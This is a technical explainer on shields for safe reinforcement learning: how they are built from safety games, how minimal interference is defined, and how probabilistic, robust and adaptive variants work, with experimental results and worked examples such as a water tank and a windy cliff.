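The winning region shows which actions are safe, but an agent that learns by itself has no access to it. A *shield* blocks or replaces an agent's unsafe actions. Engineers compute the winning region before the agent starts, and the shield checks each action against it.

Most work on shields concerns *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent tries actions, receives rewards and gradually favours the actions that earn the most. On the cliff, such an agent can learn that R is dangerous in a3 only by playing R there, probably several times, because the wind doesn't always carry it to a4. Falls are harmless in a simulator, but one could destroy a real drone. Engineers often add a penalty for unsafe actions, but the agent has to take an unsafe action before it can learn from the penalty.

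*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), points out that a trained agent may still choose an unsafe action after it has stopped exploring and only takes the actions it rates highest. The Atari agents that Giacobbe and colleagues tested had finished training but still broke many safety rules.

### From a model to a shield

In 2015 Roderick Bloem and others proposed shields for reactive systems, such as an arbiter that shares one resource between two clients, which respond continually to inputs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) adapted the idea to learning agents. Könighofer and colleagues place shielding in the tradition of supervisory control theory, which dates from the 1980s and studies how a high-level controller can disable some actions of the controllers below it. They also credit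 Nathan Fulton and André Platzer with independently developing a related method using a theorem prover.

Alshiekh and colleagues explain the construction with a hot water tank. An agent opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to save energy, but it has to learn how energy use depends on the water level. The engineers know that the tank holds 100 litres, that between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second, and that an open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

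Building the shield takes four steps:

1. **Model.** The engineers divide the water level into 100 bands of one litre each and record how the level can change. The model can be coarse, but it has to include everything that the real tank might do. It leaves out energy use, which has no bearing on safety.
2. **Specification.** They turn the safety rules into a small automaton with six states, which tracks the valve's setting and how long the valve has held it.
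3. **Safety game.** Combining 6 automaton states with 100 water levels gives 600 game states. One more state stands for a broken rule and another for a tank that has departed from the model, so the game has 602 states.
4. **Strategy.** The backward computation finds the winning region, and with it the maximally permissive strategy.

The resulting shield blocks the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because an open valve must stay open for three seconds. In that time up to 6 litres can flow in and possibly nothing flows out, and the automaton treats any level above 99 litres as a violation. When the tank runs low, the shield opens the valve and keeps it open until the level reaches 4 litres, because a closed valve must stay closed for three seconds. The tank can lose 3 litres in that time, and at least 1 litre must remain. Solving the game gives both thresholds,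 so nobody had to work them out by hand.

Engineers can connect the shield to the agent in two ways. A *pre-shield* offers the agent only the allowed actions to choose from. A *post-shield* checks the action the agent has chosen and replaces it if it is forbidden. On the cliff, a pre-shield would offer only L in a3, while a post-shield would let the agent choose R there and then replace it with L.

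A pre-shield leaves the final choice to the agent, but the learning algorithm has to accept a list of forbidden actions. Several common algorithms have versions that accept one. A post-shield works with any algorithm, but it can mislead the agent about which action led to a reward. If the agent chooses R and the shield carries out L instead, the reward that follows results from L, so Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting it to L.

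### Interfering as little as possible

A shield is *correct* if every agent that uses it satisfies the specification. Correctness alone is easy to achieve. In the cliff example, a shield that always plays L is correct, but it leaves the agent no choice of action.

Cano Córdoba therefore also defines *interference*. A post-shield interferes with an agent in a situation where the agent might choose an action that the shield would replace. A pre-shield interferes where the agent, if free to choose, might take an action that isn't on the shield's list. The *interference set* of a shield and an agent contains all such situations. A shield that lets every action through always has an empty interference set, but it is usually not correct.

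A shield is *minimally correct* if it is correct and, for every agent, its interference set lies inside the interference set of every other correct shield. It must therefore leave the agent alone in every situation where at least one correct shield would, rather than just interfere less often overall.

In a safety game, the maximally permissive winning strategy gives such a shield. It is correct because it never lets play leave the winning region. It is also minimal, because it forbids an action in a state only if the action leads out of the winning region. If another shield allowed that action, an agent could choose it, and the environment could then force play into an unsafe state whatever the agent and the shield did next, so the other shield would not be correct. On the cliff, this action is R in a3.

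This argument assumes that play can reach the state while the other shield is active. Suppose the walker starts in a1 and the other shield blocks R there. The walker then stays in a1 forever, so the shield could allow R in a3 without any risk. It would be correct and would interfere less in a3 than the maximally permissive strategy does, but only because it interferes more in a1. To rule out such cases, correctness has to mean that the shield keeps the agent safe when play starts from any state in the winning region, not just the given starting state.

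A minimally correct shield never interferes with an agent that is already correct. Such an agent's own behaviour can serve as a correct shield that allows exactly what the agent would do anyway. Because this shield never interferes with the agent, a minimally correct shield can't either. The minimally correct pre-shield is unique, while minimally correct post-shields can differ only in which safe actions they substitute.

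Cano Córdoba notes that an earlier definition, from 2017, fails in some cases because it requires a shield to allow every play that never enters an unsafe state. In one such play on the cliff, the agent chooses R in a3 and the wind then pushes it to a2. But the shield has to decide whether to allow R before the wind moves, so it can't allow this play without also allowing the one that ends in X.

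Some specifications have correct shields but no minimally correct one. In Cano Córdoba's example, the agent can only play *a* or *b*, and the specification requires at least one *a*. An agent that always plays *b* violates it, so a correct shield must eventually change a *b* to an *a*. If the shield does so after five *b*'s in a row, it interferes with an agent that plays *b* ten times and then *a*, even though that agent satisfies the specification without help. Waiting longer doesn't help, because for any waiting time, some agent would have played *a* just afterwards.

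"At least one *a*" is not a safety rule, because no finite sequence of *b*'s violates it. A deadline would make it one, as with the walker who had to reach a3. Without a deadline, a shield can still stop the agent from making its goal impossible, such as by preventing a drone from draining its battery on the way to its destination. Könighofer and colleagues explain that keeping the goal possible can be enough if the agent is sure to try every allowed action eventually, as agents that sometimes act at random do. For other agents, the shield must eventually force an action, and one option is to assign penalties to interventions and violations and weigh them against each other.

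### Choosing the replacement

The theorem does not specify which safe action a post-shield should substitute. Alshiekh and colleagues allow any safe action, as long as the choice is fixed in advance. They also propose that the agent submit a ranked list of actions, and that the shield carry out the first safe one. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) lists further options, such as always braking, taking the action with the lowest risk, or taking the safe action that the agent expects to earn the most reward.

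Distance from danger is a natural criterion for choosing a replacement action, because one that only just avoids danger may make another intervention necessary in the next round. Suppose the walker on the cliff can also stand still in a3. If the agent keeps trying to play R, a shield that replaces R with standing still intervenes in every round. If the shield uses L instead, the agent moves to a2, where R is allowed, so the shield intervenes only in every second round. A shield that maximises the robustness value would choose L, since a2 has value 2 and a3 has value 1.

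The environment moves after the replacement, so the shield can't choose the next state. For each safe action, Cano Córdoba's method averages the robustness values of the states that could follow, treating the environment's possible moves as equally likely. It then picks the action with the highest average. Treating the moves as equally likely is much more optimistic than the assumption behind the shield, but it can't make the shield unsafe, because the method chooses only among safe actions.

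Cano Córdoba tested shields in a grid where a robot collects treasures and must never collide with a child who chases it somewhat randomly. The results are averages over 100 games of 2,000 steps each. With no delay in the robot's observations, the pre-shield intervened 117.4 times per game and the robot collected 50.1 treasures. A post-shield that maximised the robustness value intervened only 90.9 times, but the robot collected 42.5 treasures. The robot probably collected fewer treasures because this post-shield moved it away from the child regardless of where the next treasure was. The experiment didn't include a post-shield that chose safe replacements arbitrarily, so it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from using distance.

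### What shields do to learning

Alshiekh and colleagues compared agents with and without shields on five tasks:

| Task | Time to compute the shield | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robot in a 9×9 grid with walls | under 2 seconds | The shielded robot learned faster, and only unshielded robots received negative rewards |
| Robot in a 15×9 grid with a moving obstacle | under 2 seconds | Only a shielded robot that submitted three ranked actions, without penalties, found the best path |
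| Car driving around a block | 2 seconds | The shielded car never crashed, and the unshielded car was still crashing at the end |
| Water tank | under 1 second | Both agents found the best policy, but the shielded one did so much sooner |
| Maze with a ghost, as in Pac-Man | under 7 seconds | The shielded agent cleared the maze from the first attempt |

These tasks are small, and the two robot grids used an exact model of the environment. The results show that a shield can help learning when a good model is available, but not how well one works with a poor model.

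Pranger and Könighofer tried to make shields easier to use. Their software, TempestPy, connects a program that computes shields to the standard tools for reinforcement learning. Their test environments, MiniGridSafe, add slippery floors and moving opponents to a popular collection of grid worlds. In the adversarial environment, the agent has to reach a goal without letting an opponent catch it. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for being caught and −0.01 for every step. They trained one version of the agent with a pre-shield that allowed no risk and another without a shield, and averaged five training runs for each.

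The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding the opponent. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid the opponent effectively. It kept getting caught throughout training, and its reward stayed low. The opponent in this test follows a fixed patrol route, but the shield is designed to handle the worst possible moves, so its guarantee also covers far more dangerous opponents.

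In the other environment, a slippery cliff above lava, the agent slips north or south with probability 0.1, depending on the tilt of the floor. Pranger and Könighofer used probabilistic shields, which allow an action if its risk is small enough. With risk limits of 1% and 0.1%, the agents earned high rewards early and rarely fell into the lava. The unshielded agent also eventually earned a reasonable reward, but it fell in throughout training. A designer who looked only at its reward could easily have missed these falls.

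A shield doesn't always improve the final result. Könighofer and colleagues trained a drone to deliver packages while a second drone could try to collide with it, again with five runs per version. The unshielded drone eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned about as much reward as the shielded one. But the shielded drone never collided, even during training, and it learned in a fraction of the time because the shield handled the hard part of the task, avoiding the other drone.

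Shields often speed up learning because the agent doesn't waste attempts on dangerous parts of the environment. This helps most when rewards are rare. Könighofer and colleagues warn that a shield can also slow learning, because visits to unsafe states can help an agent understand its task, and replacing its actions can slow exploration. Some learning algorithms are guaranteed to converge, and they keep that guarantee under a shield as long as its corrections don't change over time, because the shield and the environment then form an ordinary MDP in which the algorithm learns.

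The agent may come to depend on its shield. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways to treat an unsafe action that the shield has replaced. If the agent is penalized for the unsafe action, it can learn to avoid it without ever carrying it out, but this isn't guaranteed. If the agent instead receives the reward that the replacement earned, it has no reason to avoid the unsafe action. Either way, the shield has to stay on after training. A pre-shield has the same problem. An agent that has never been able to play R in a3 has no experience of what R does there, so it might well choose R once the shield is gone.

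### How far the guarantee goes

The main criticism of shields is that their guarantee holds only for the model. If the valve on the water tank let in 3 litres per second instead of 2, the shield would still allow the agent to open it at 93 litres, and three seconds later the tank could need to hold 102 litres. The game's rules reflect this limit, because the agent wins as soon as the tank does something the model excludes. Könighofer and colleagues add that a shield can keep the agent out of states marked as collisions but can't ensure that a camera recognises the obstacle.

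Alshiekh and colleagues reply that some model is unavoidable. If an action's safety depends on the state of the environment, no method can identify the safe actions without information about that environment. The model needs much less detail than one for planning the whole task. For example, the model for the delivery drone's shield can omit the temperature and the drone's destination.

Engineers can also make the model pessimistic. For tests in a driving simulator, Cano Córdoba assumed that cars accelerate harder and brake less well than they really do. The model for two cars at a crossing had 51 possible distances and 21 possible speeds for each car, or about 1.1 million combinations. Computing the shield took 1.5 seconds when the agent saw the other car without delay. The shielded car avoided every collision in the tests, but rounding errors occasionally put the system in a state where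 the game had no safe strategy. The guarantee didn't apply at those moments, so the fact that no collisions happened then is weaker evidence that the shield works. Könighofer and colleagues recommend preparing a fallback for such states, such as braking, landing or taking the least risky action.

Building the model can take a lot of work. Pranger and Könighofer give this and the lack of convenient software as the two main reasons why few people use shields. Building a model requires a specialised modelling language and the skill to leave out details without leaving out any dangers. MiniGridSafe generates its models automatically, but only for its own grid worlds. This also means that the model always matches the environment, so the experiments can't show what happens when it doesn't. The software lists every state separately, which limits it to small problems. Könighofer and colleagues say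 the best methods can handle billions of states, but they expect real applications to need far more. In the abstract of a talk, Könighofer (2026) calls an accurate world model the central assumption of shielding and points to recent progress in learning such models.

The other common criticism is that a pessimistic model makes shields overcautious. Cano Córdoba acknowledges that planning for the worst case can limit performance excessively and make users lose trust in a system that seems needlessly cautious. Minimal correctness partly answers this criticism, because no shield could block less and still give the same guarantee for the same model. Anyone who wants a more permissive shield must assume that the environment can do less or accept some risk, and both weaken the guarantee.

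Allowing a small risk can greatly increase an agent's reward. In another test by Könighofer and colleagues, a drone had to fly past buildings in wind that had a 5% chance of blowing it off course. A shield that allowed no risk made the drone fly around a building, which lowered its reward. With a shield that allowed a 3% risk of a crash within 20 steps, the drone flew between the buildings, learned faster and earned more reward than with no shield.

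## What changes when the environment is random rather than hostile?

When the environment is random, safety depends on how likely the agent is to reach an unsafe state, rather than on whether the environment can force it into one. The shield that let a drone fly between buildings, for example, allowed a 3% risk of a crash. That limit makes sense only if the wind is random. Against a hostile wind, there is no probability to limit, because the drone either can rule out a crash or can't.

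### The lowest possible risk

Let $p(s)$ be the lowest probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from $s$ under any policy. In an MDP, $p$ is 1 at the unsafe states, and everywhere else it satisfies

$$p(s) = \min_{a} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, p(s'),$$

where $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. In the game, the environment's part of this rule was a maximum over its moves. Here it is an average, weighted by how likely each outcome is. As with the attractor, the correct solution is the least one, because setting $p$ to 1 everywhere also satisfies the equation.

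If a fair coin replaces the wind in the cliff example, $p$ is one half in a4 and 0 in the other three states, and playing R once in a3 carries a risk of one quarter.

If no risk is acceptable, a random environment can be treated as a hostile one. In a finite MDP, $p(s)$ is 0 exactly when some policy avoids the unsafe states under every possible outcome, which means that $s$ is in the winning region. A shield that tolerates no risk therefore blocks R in a3 whether the bad gust comes half the time or once in a million. In some systems every policy carries some risk, so no shield can guarantee safety.

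The usual way to compute $p$ is value iteration, which starts with 1 at the unsafe states and 0 elsewhere and applies the equation repeatedly. The values approach $p$ from below, so stopping early underestimates the risk. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) point out in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a safety guarantee needs an upper bound. They use interval iteration, which converges to $p$ from above and below.

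### Thresholds for single actions

The simplest probabilistic shields test one action at a time. Cano Córdoba describes two such tests, both based on the probability that the agent stays safe if it takes the action now and then plays as safely as possible. An *absolute threshold* $\lambda$ requires this probability to be at least $\lambda$. A *relative threshold* requires it to be at least $\lambda$ times the probability for the safest available action.

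Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.6 and the safest action in some state keeps the agent safe with probability 0.75. The absolute threshold allows actions with a safety probability of at least 0.6, and the relative threshold allows those with at least 0.45. The absolute threshold is therefore stricter in dangerous states, but it may leave no allowed action. On the cliff with $\lambda = 0.7$, the absolute threshold rejects both actions in a4, because each gives a probability of only 0.5. The shield then has to fall back on the safest action, which a relative threshold always allows.

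Neither test limits the agent's overall risk. With $\lambda = 0.7$, R in a3 passes both, since the agent can still stay safe with probability 0.75. But an agent that always plays R eventually reaches X with probability 1, because it never switches to the safe play that both tests assume will follow.

Cano Córdoba gives an even smaller example. An agent in a start state chooses between two actions:

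- Action *a* returns it to the start with probability 0.9 and kills it otherwise.
- Action *b* kills it with probability 0.01 and otherwise makes it safe forever.

The safest choice is *b*, which gives a survival probability of 0.99. If the agent plays *a* once and then *b*, it survives with probability 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891. A relative threshold of 0.9 requires a survival probability of at least 0.9 times that of the safest choice, which is also 0.891, so the shield allows *a*.

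Now suppose the agent chooses *a* 99% of the time, on every visit to the start. Its probability $x$ of dying satisfies

$$x = 0.99\,(0.1 + 0.9x) + 0.01 \times 0.01,$$

which gives $x \approx 0.91$. Every action passed the test, yet the agent dies in about nine plays out of ten. By changing the numbers, Cano Córdoba can bring the death rate as close to 1 as desired while keeping $\lambda$ as close to 1 as desired. An absolute threshold of 0.9 would block *a* here, but one of 0.89 would let it through with the same result.

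A threshold of this kind gives a *local guarantee*, which limits the risk of each action, but people usually want a *global guarantee*, which limits the risk of the whole play. Cano Córdoba proves that the relative-threshold shield is minimally correct for its own local rule, so a better way of enforcing that rule wouldn't provide a global guarantee. Requiring the agent's overall probability of staying safe to be at least $\lambda$ would limit the risk of the whole play, but this requirement doesn't fit the thesis's definition of a correct shield. That definition sorts individual plays into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and a single play has no probability of staying safe because it either reaches an unsafe state or doesn't.

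### Why no shield can allow every safe policy

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, ask what a shield with a global guarantee could look like. They consider post-shields that can take the whole history of play into account, and they want two properties:

- **Safety:** whatever policy the agent follows, the shielded agent's risk stays within the limit.
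- **Permissiveness:** if a policy already stays within the limit, the shield never changes it.

If the limit is 0, the classical shield has both properties. But Heck and colleagues prove that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP with five states in which no shield has both.

In their example the limit is 0.5. A coin toss sends the agent to one of two rooms, each of which offers a harmless action and a fatal one. Three policies matter:

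| Policy | In room 1 | In room 2 | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | fatal | harmless | 0.5 |
| B | harmless | fatal | 0.5 |
| C | fatal | fatal | 1 |

Policies A and B are within the limit, so a permissive shield must not interfere with them. It must therefore allow the fatal action in room 1, because the agent might be following A, and in room 2, because the agent might be following B. An agent following C can then take the fatal action in either room, so it always dies. Telling A from C in room 1 would require knowing what the agent would have done in room 2, which this play never visits. For other limits, adding a random step before the coin toss gives the same result.

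A probability limit lets the agent offset risk in one branch of the future with safety in another, so whether an action is acceptable can depend on branches that a shield doesn't observe. This problem doesn't arise in a game against a hostile environment, because an action that lets the environment force an unsafe state is unacceptable whatever the agent would have done in other branches.

The proof assumes that the shield has no advance access to the agent's whole policy. With that access, it could calculate the risk and stop only C. But this would give up one of the main attractions of shields, which is that they work without any information about how the agent makes decisions.

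### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

Since no shield can have both properties, Heck and colleagues weaken one at a time. Suppose an agent twice faces a choice between a gamble that kills it with probability 0.1 and a harmless alternative. It then faces an unavoidable danger that also kills it with probability 0.1. Its total risk is 0.1 if it never gambles, 0.19 if it gambles once and 0.271 if it gambles twice. With a limit of 0.2, it may gamble once but not twice. The shield should therefore allow the second gamble only if the agent declined the first, so it has to keep track of what the agent did.

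The *optimistic shield* keeps a running total of the extra risk the agent has taken. For each choice so far, it takes the amount by which the choice raised the lowest possible risk and multiplies it by the probability of having reached that point:

$$\text{incurred risk} = \sum_{k} \Pr(h_k)\,\big(p(s_k, a_k) - p(s_k)\big).$$

Here $h_k$ is the history before choice $k$, and $p(s_k, a_k)$ is the lowest possible risk after taking action $a_k$ in $s_k$. The shield allows a choice if it keeps the total at or below the limit minus the lowest possible risk at the start, which is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 in the example. The first gamble adds 0.09, so the shield allows it. The second would add 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081 and bring the total to 0.171, so the shield blocks it.

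The *pessimistic shield* starts from the risk of the worst possible policy and adds up how much the agent has reduced it. The worst policy here has a risk of 0.271, and the agent must reduce this by at least 0.071 before the shield allows a gamble. The shield blocks the first gamble. This reduces the risk by 0.081, so the shield allows the second.

Both shields keep the agent within the limit in this example, but they differ in what they assume about the room the agent didn't visit. The optimistic shield assumes that the agent plays as safely as possible there, so it allows the fatal action in both rooms and lets policy C through. The pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the other room, so it blocks the fatal action in both and interferes with A and B. In general, the optimistic shield allows every safe policy but also some unsafe ones, while the pessimistic shield is always safe but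 blocks some safe policies.

A *saturated shield* is a safe shield that would become unsafe if it allowed any additional policy. In the example, one saturated shield allows the fatal action only in room 1 and another allows it only in room 2. Others divide the risk, for example by letting the agent choose the fatal action with probability up to 0.3 in room 1 and up to 0.7 in room 2. Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but they have no general algorithm that produces one outright.

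They instead work towards one gradually. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then go through situations and choices from the agent's logs. They allow each choice if the worst policy permitted by the enlarged shield would still respect the limit. The order matters because the first fatal action in the log uses up the whole allowance.

The shield can also grow while the agent is running. An online version blocks a new choice the first time the agent proposes it and, if the limit permits, allows it from the next episode on. Updating the shield during an episode would be unsafe. Whether the play went to room 1 or room 2, the shield would add the fatal action there and allow it immediately, so Policy C would succeed in either case.

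Heck and colleagues tested the shields on a slippery corridor with a pit, a power management problem and two drone delivery tasks. They ran each task with three agents and three risk limits, for 36 combinations. The selected results show the percentage of the agent's choices that each shield allowed, with the resulting risk in brackets. The local shield blocks any action that raises the lowest possible risk by more than a fixed amount.

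| Task and agent | Limit | Risk without a shield | Classical shield | Local shield | Shield built from logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, greedy | 0.1 | 0.125 | 2% (0) | 2% (0) | 20% (0.100) |
| Power management, greedy | 0.05 | 0.479 | 77% (0) | 100% (0.479) | 85% (0.050) |
| Smaller drone task, greedy | 0.2 | 0.240 | 21% (0) | 100% (0.240) | 66% (0.200) |
| Smaller drone task, timid | 0.2 | 0.014 | 55% (0) | 100% (0.014) | 86% (0.011) |

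The local shield exceeded the limit in 12 of the 36 combinations. It often behaved either like the classical shield or like no shield. The shields built from logs stayed within the limit and were usually less restrictive than the other safe shields. The pessimistic shield was as restrictive as the classical one.

The new method can restrict an agent more than necessary. The timid drone's risk was already far below the limit, so the ideal shield would have blocked none of its choices, but the constructed shield blocked about one in seven. Building a shield also takes a lot of data, although in most cases the shield came close to its final level of permissiveness within 40,000 steps. Ignoring history can reduce the need for data, because a choice that the shield allows once is then always allowed in the same state. This made the shield more permissive in the power management task, but in the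 smaller drone task with the greedy agent, the share of allowed choices fell from 66% to 24%. In all four tasks, some policy has no risk, so the experiments don't cover systems in which some danger is unavoidable.

### Letting the agent budget its risk

The impossibility theorem doesn't apply if the agent tells the shield more. In the 2025 method of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, the agent starts with a risk budget equal to the limit. With every action, it also announces the budget it will have in each state that could come next. The shield enforces two conditions:

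- The average of the announced budgets, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, must not exceed the current budget.
- No state may receive a budget below the lowest risk achievable from it.

In the two-room example, an agent following policy A announces a budget of 1 for room 1 and 0 for room 2. These average to 0.5, so the shield accepts them. Policy B swaps the two budgets and is also accepted. Policy C would need a budget of 1 in both rooms, so the shield rejects it before the coin toss. The agent has to commit in advance to a budget for the room it won't visit, which is information an ordinary shield lacks.

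The method also fixes the problem of repeated risks. Suppose the agent on the coin-toss cliff is in a3 with a budget of 0.25. If it plays R, it needs a budget of 0.5 for a4, because it can't do better there. The budgets for a2 and a4 must average 0.25, which leaves 0 for a2. If the coin sends it to a2, it can never play R in a3 again. A local threshold would allow the same gamble on every visit.

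The budget becomes part of the state, and an ordinary learning algorithm learns both how to act and how to allocate its risk. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every memoryless policy in this enlarged MDP respects the limit. If the values of $p$ are exact, the best such policy also achieves as much reward as any safe policy in the original MDP. If upper bounds replace the exact values, the reward approaches this optimum as the bounds tighten, provided some policy has a risk strictly below the limit.

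The tests used PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, on a streaming task, several grid worlds and a version of Pac-Man with more than 100,000 safety-relevant states. The shielded agent stayed within the risk limits, which ranged from 0.1% to 5%, during and after training. In the grid worlds with a goal worth a reward of 1, it eventually earned nearly that much. It learned slowly in the two tasks where it had to get past lava, because the direct route was too dangerous and it had to find a detour.

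Two established methods that learn to respect a limit, but don't guarantee that they will, seemed to learn it but earned much less reward in every task. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suspect that these methods learn slowly when the limit is strict. The longest training run had 500,000 steps, so the experiments don't show how the methods would compare after much longer training.

### When the probabilities are unknown

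All the guarantees so far assume known probabilities. In practice, people estimate them from data, and an estimate can be too low. Suppose we toss the cliff's coin 100 times and get 50 heads. The standard 95% confidence interval for the probability of heads runs from about 0.40 to 0.60. If the probability of a bad gust were 0.60 in both a3 and a4, the risk of R in a3 would be 0.36 instead of 0.25. A shield built on the estimate of 0.50 would then let the agent exceed a risk limit of 0.3.

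Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build the shield on the whole interval. Their model is a *robust MDP*, in which each action has a set of possible probability distributions and an adversary picks one of them every time. The lowest possible risk becomes

$$p(s) = \min_{a}\ \max_{\mu \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} \mu(s')\, p(s'),$$

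where $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ is the set of distributions for action $a$ in $s$. This equation covers the whole range between chance and hostility. If each set contains a single distribution, the model is an ordinary MDP. If each set contains every distribution over the possible next states, the adversary can choose the next state outright, which gives the hostile environment of the safety game. Collecting data shrinks the sets and so takes power away from the adversary.

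The shield again gives the agent a risk budget, but the announced budgets must now fit within its current budget even under the worst distribution in the set. If the sets contain the true probabilities, every policy that the shield allows stays within the limit. To ensure with 95% confidence that all the sets contain them, the method divides the permitted 5% chance of error among all the transitions, which makes each interval wider than it would be if its transition were estimated alone.

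The method needs a simulator that lets it sample every action in every state. It also needs either a list of the possible transitions or a known minimum probability for any transition that can occur. Without either, the agent could never rule out a rare disaster, even after a million harmless samples.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared robust shields with shields built on point estimates in two variants of each of three tasks, using between 10 and 20,000 samples per action and state. With small and moderate samples, the robust shields met the required level of safety, but the point-estimate shields often missed it, even though their agents earned high rewards. With very little data, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no robust shield could meet the limit. More data brought the rewards close to those of an agent whose shield used the true probabilities. Each measurement of safety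 used only 15 episodes, repeated for three training runs, which is too few to check a small risk limit closely, so the main support for the guarantee is the proof.

Sampling in a simulator hurts nobody, even when a simulated drone crashes. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that has to collect its data while it learns, possibly in the real world. They assume that the possible transitions are known but their probabilities are not. The program counts the outcomes as the agent explores, and after every 1,000 episodes it re-estimates the probabilities and rebuilds the shield.

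The shield can treat uncertainty about an action's risk in two ways. Suppose the risk is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%. A *robust* shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action, while an *optimistic* one uses the lower figure and allows it. (This optimism is about the probabilities, not about the agent's other choices as in Heck and colleagues.) A robust shield is safer at first but can trap the agent, because blocking an action also stops the agent from collecting data that might show the action is safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield and act at random 5% of the time.

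This means the method can't guarantee safety during training. It can't guarantee safety afterwards either, because the shield uses a local threshold (a 5% risk within the next 100 rounds) that doesn't account for the risk the agent has already taken. If no action meets the threshold, the shield allows any action whose risk is within one percentage point of the lowest available.

Averaged over 100 training runs, the robust version made a large difference in some tasks. In one, the agent earns rewards for visiting checkpoints near a gravity well. Without a shield, its final policy crashed in 99.2% of episodes. With the adaptive shield, it crashed in about 4%, roughly as often as with a shield that used the true probabilities. But it earned less than half as much reward as it did with the true-probability shield, because the intervals made it avoid higher-reward routes that were safe enough.

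The robust shield didn't always lead to a safer policy than the optimistic one. In a task where an aircraft has to avoid another that changes altitude at random, the final policy trained with the robust shield was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes. The agent had found an imperfect route early and flown it often, so its intervals were narrow. Less familiar routes had wide intervals and therefore looked more dangerous, so the shield kept the agent on the imperfect route.

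Rebuilding the shield more often can also lower the reward. In a task where an ant has to walk around a predator, rebuilding it every 250 or 500 episodes gave the final policy a negative average reward, while rebuilding it every 1,000 episodes gave a positive one.

Safety can depend on how many rounds the shield looks ahead. In another task, the agent chooses between two roads and then follows its choice for 100 rounds. One road is safe, and the other gives a higher reward but becomes more dangerous over time. Shields that looked ahead 75 rounds or fewer let the agent take the dangerous road, and 40.1% of the final policy's episodes were unsafe. With a lookahead of 100 rounds, the agent took the safe road and 0% of episodes were unsafe.

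## How much depends on what the environment may do?

Every measure so far depends on which moves the environment may make. On the cliff, R is unsafe in a3 only because the wind can make it lead to a4. If a fence rules that out, R always leads from a3 to a2 and becomes safe.

Giving the wind extra moves has the opposite effect. If L in a3 can also lead to a4, both actions in a3 can lead there, so a3 is lost. Then a2 is lost too, because the wind can move the agent from a2 to a3 whatever the agent plays. If L in a1 can also lead to a2, no safe state remains.

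| What the wind may do | Winning region | Actions a shield blocks there | Robustness value of a1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never choose a4 after R in a3 | a1, a2, a3 | none | infinite |
| The original moves | a1, a2, a3 | R in a3 | 3 |
| Also choose a4 after L in a3 | a1 | R in a1 | 1 |
| Also choose a2 after L in a1 | none | | 0 |

The agent has the same actions in all four rows. *Shielded Analysis* (Hsain and Almuhammadi, 2026) proves that taking moves away from the environment never shrinks the winning region, because it gives the environment no new way into the attractor. Taking actions away from the agent can shrink the winning region, because the lost action may have been the only safe one.

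### When both sides move at once

The order of moves also matters. On the cliff, the wind moves second, so it can respond to the agent's action. Suppose that the agent stands behind one of two windows and the environment throws a snowball at one of them. The environment always hits if it sees where the agent stands before throwing, and the agent always escapes if it sees the throw in time to move. If both choose at the same time, each can toss a coin to pick a window, and the chance of a hit is one half. An agent that favoured one window would do worse, because the environment could aim there.

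This is a one-round version of a game by de Alfaro and colleagues. They point out that an opponent can counter a deterministic strategy as if it saw each move in advance, so a player can keep a move secret only by randomising.

If the environment can keep throwing until it hits, and picks a window by coin toss each time, it eventually hits with probability 1, after two throws on average. But it can't force a hit within any fixed number of rounds, because it might keep missing. The attractor therefore doesn't contain this state, and the state's forced distance is infinite. A state outside the attractor is safe when the sides take turns, but may not be when they move at once.

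De Alfaro and colleagues distinguish three degrees of certainty with which one side can reach its target:

| The environment can reach an unsafe state | Number of rounds it needs | Time to find all such states |
|---|---|---|
| in every play | bounded | linear |
| with probability 1 | only the average is bounded | quadratic |
| with probability as near 1 as it likes | not even the average is bounded | quadratic |

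The three sets of states coincide if the sides take turns and nothing is random.

Another snowball game shows why the last row is needed. A runner hides behind a small hill and wants to get home, and the agent has a single snowball. The runner is the environment, and the unsafe event is that the runner gets home. In each round, both choose at once:

| | Agent waits | Agent throws |
|---|---|---|
| Runner hides | they play another round | the snowball is gone and the runner gets home |
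| Runner runs | the runner gets home | the snowball hits the runner, and the agent is safe forever |

Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues (2024), in *Memoryless Strategies in Stochastic Reachability Games*, work out the chances. Suppose the runner runs with probability $\varepsilon$ in each round and the agent throws with probability $x$. The probability $h$ that the runner gets home satisfies

$$h = \varepsilon(1-x) + (1-\varepsilon)x + (1-\varepsilon)(1-x)h,$$

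where the last term covers the case in which both hold back and play again. Solving for $h$ gives

$$h = 1 - \frac{x\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + x(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

The agent's best choice is $x = 1$, which makes $h$ equal to $1-\varepsilon$. A runner who runs with probability 0.01 in each round therefore gets home with probability at least 0.99, and a smaller positive probability of running can bring this bound as close to 1 as desired.

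However, no single strategy lets the runner succeed with probability exactly 1. If the runner never runs while the agent holds the snowball, the agent can wait forever. If the runner might run in some round, the agent can throw in that round, with some chance of a hit.

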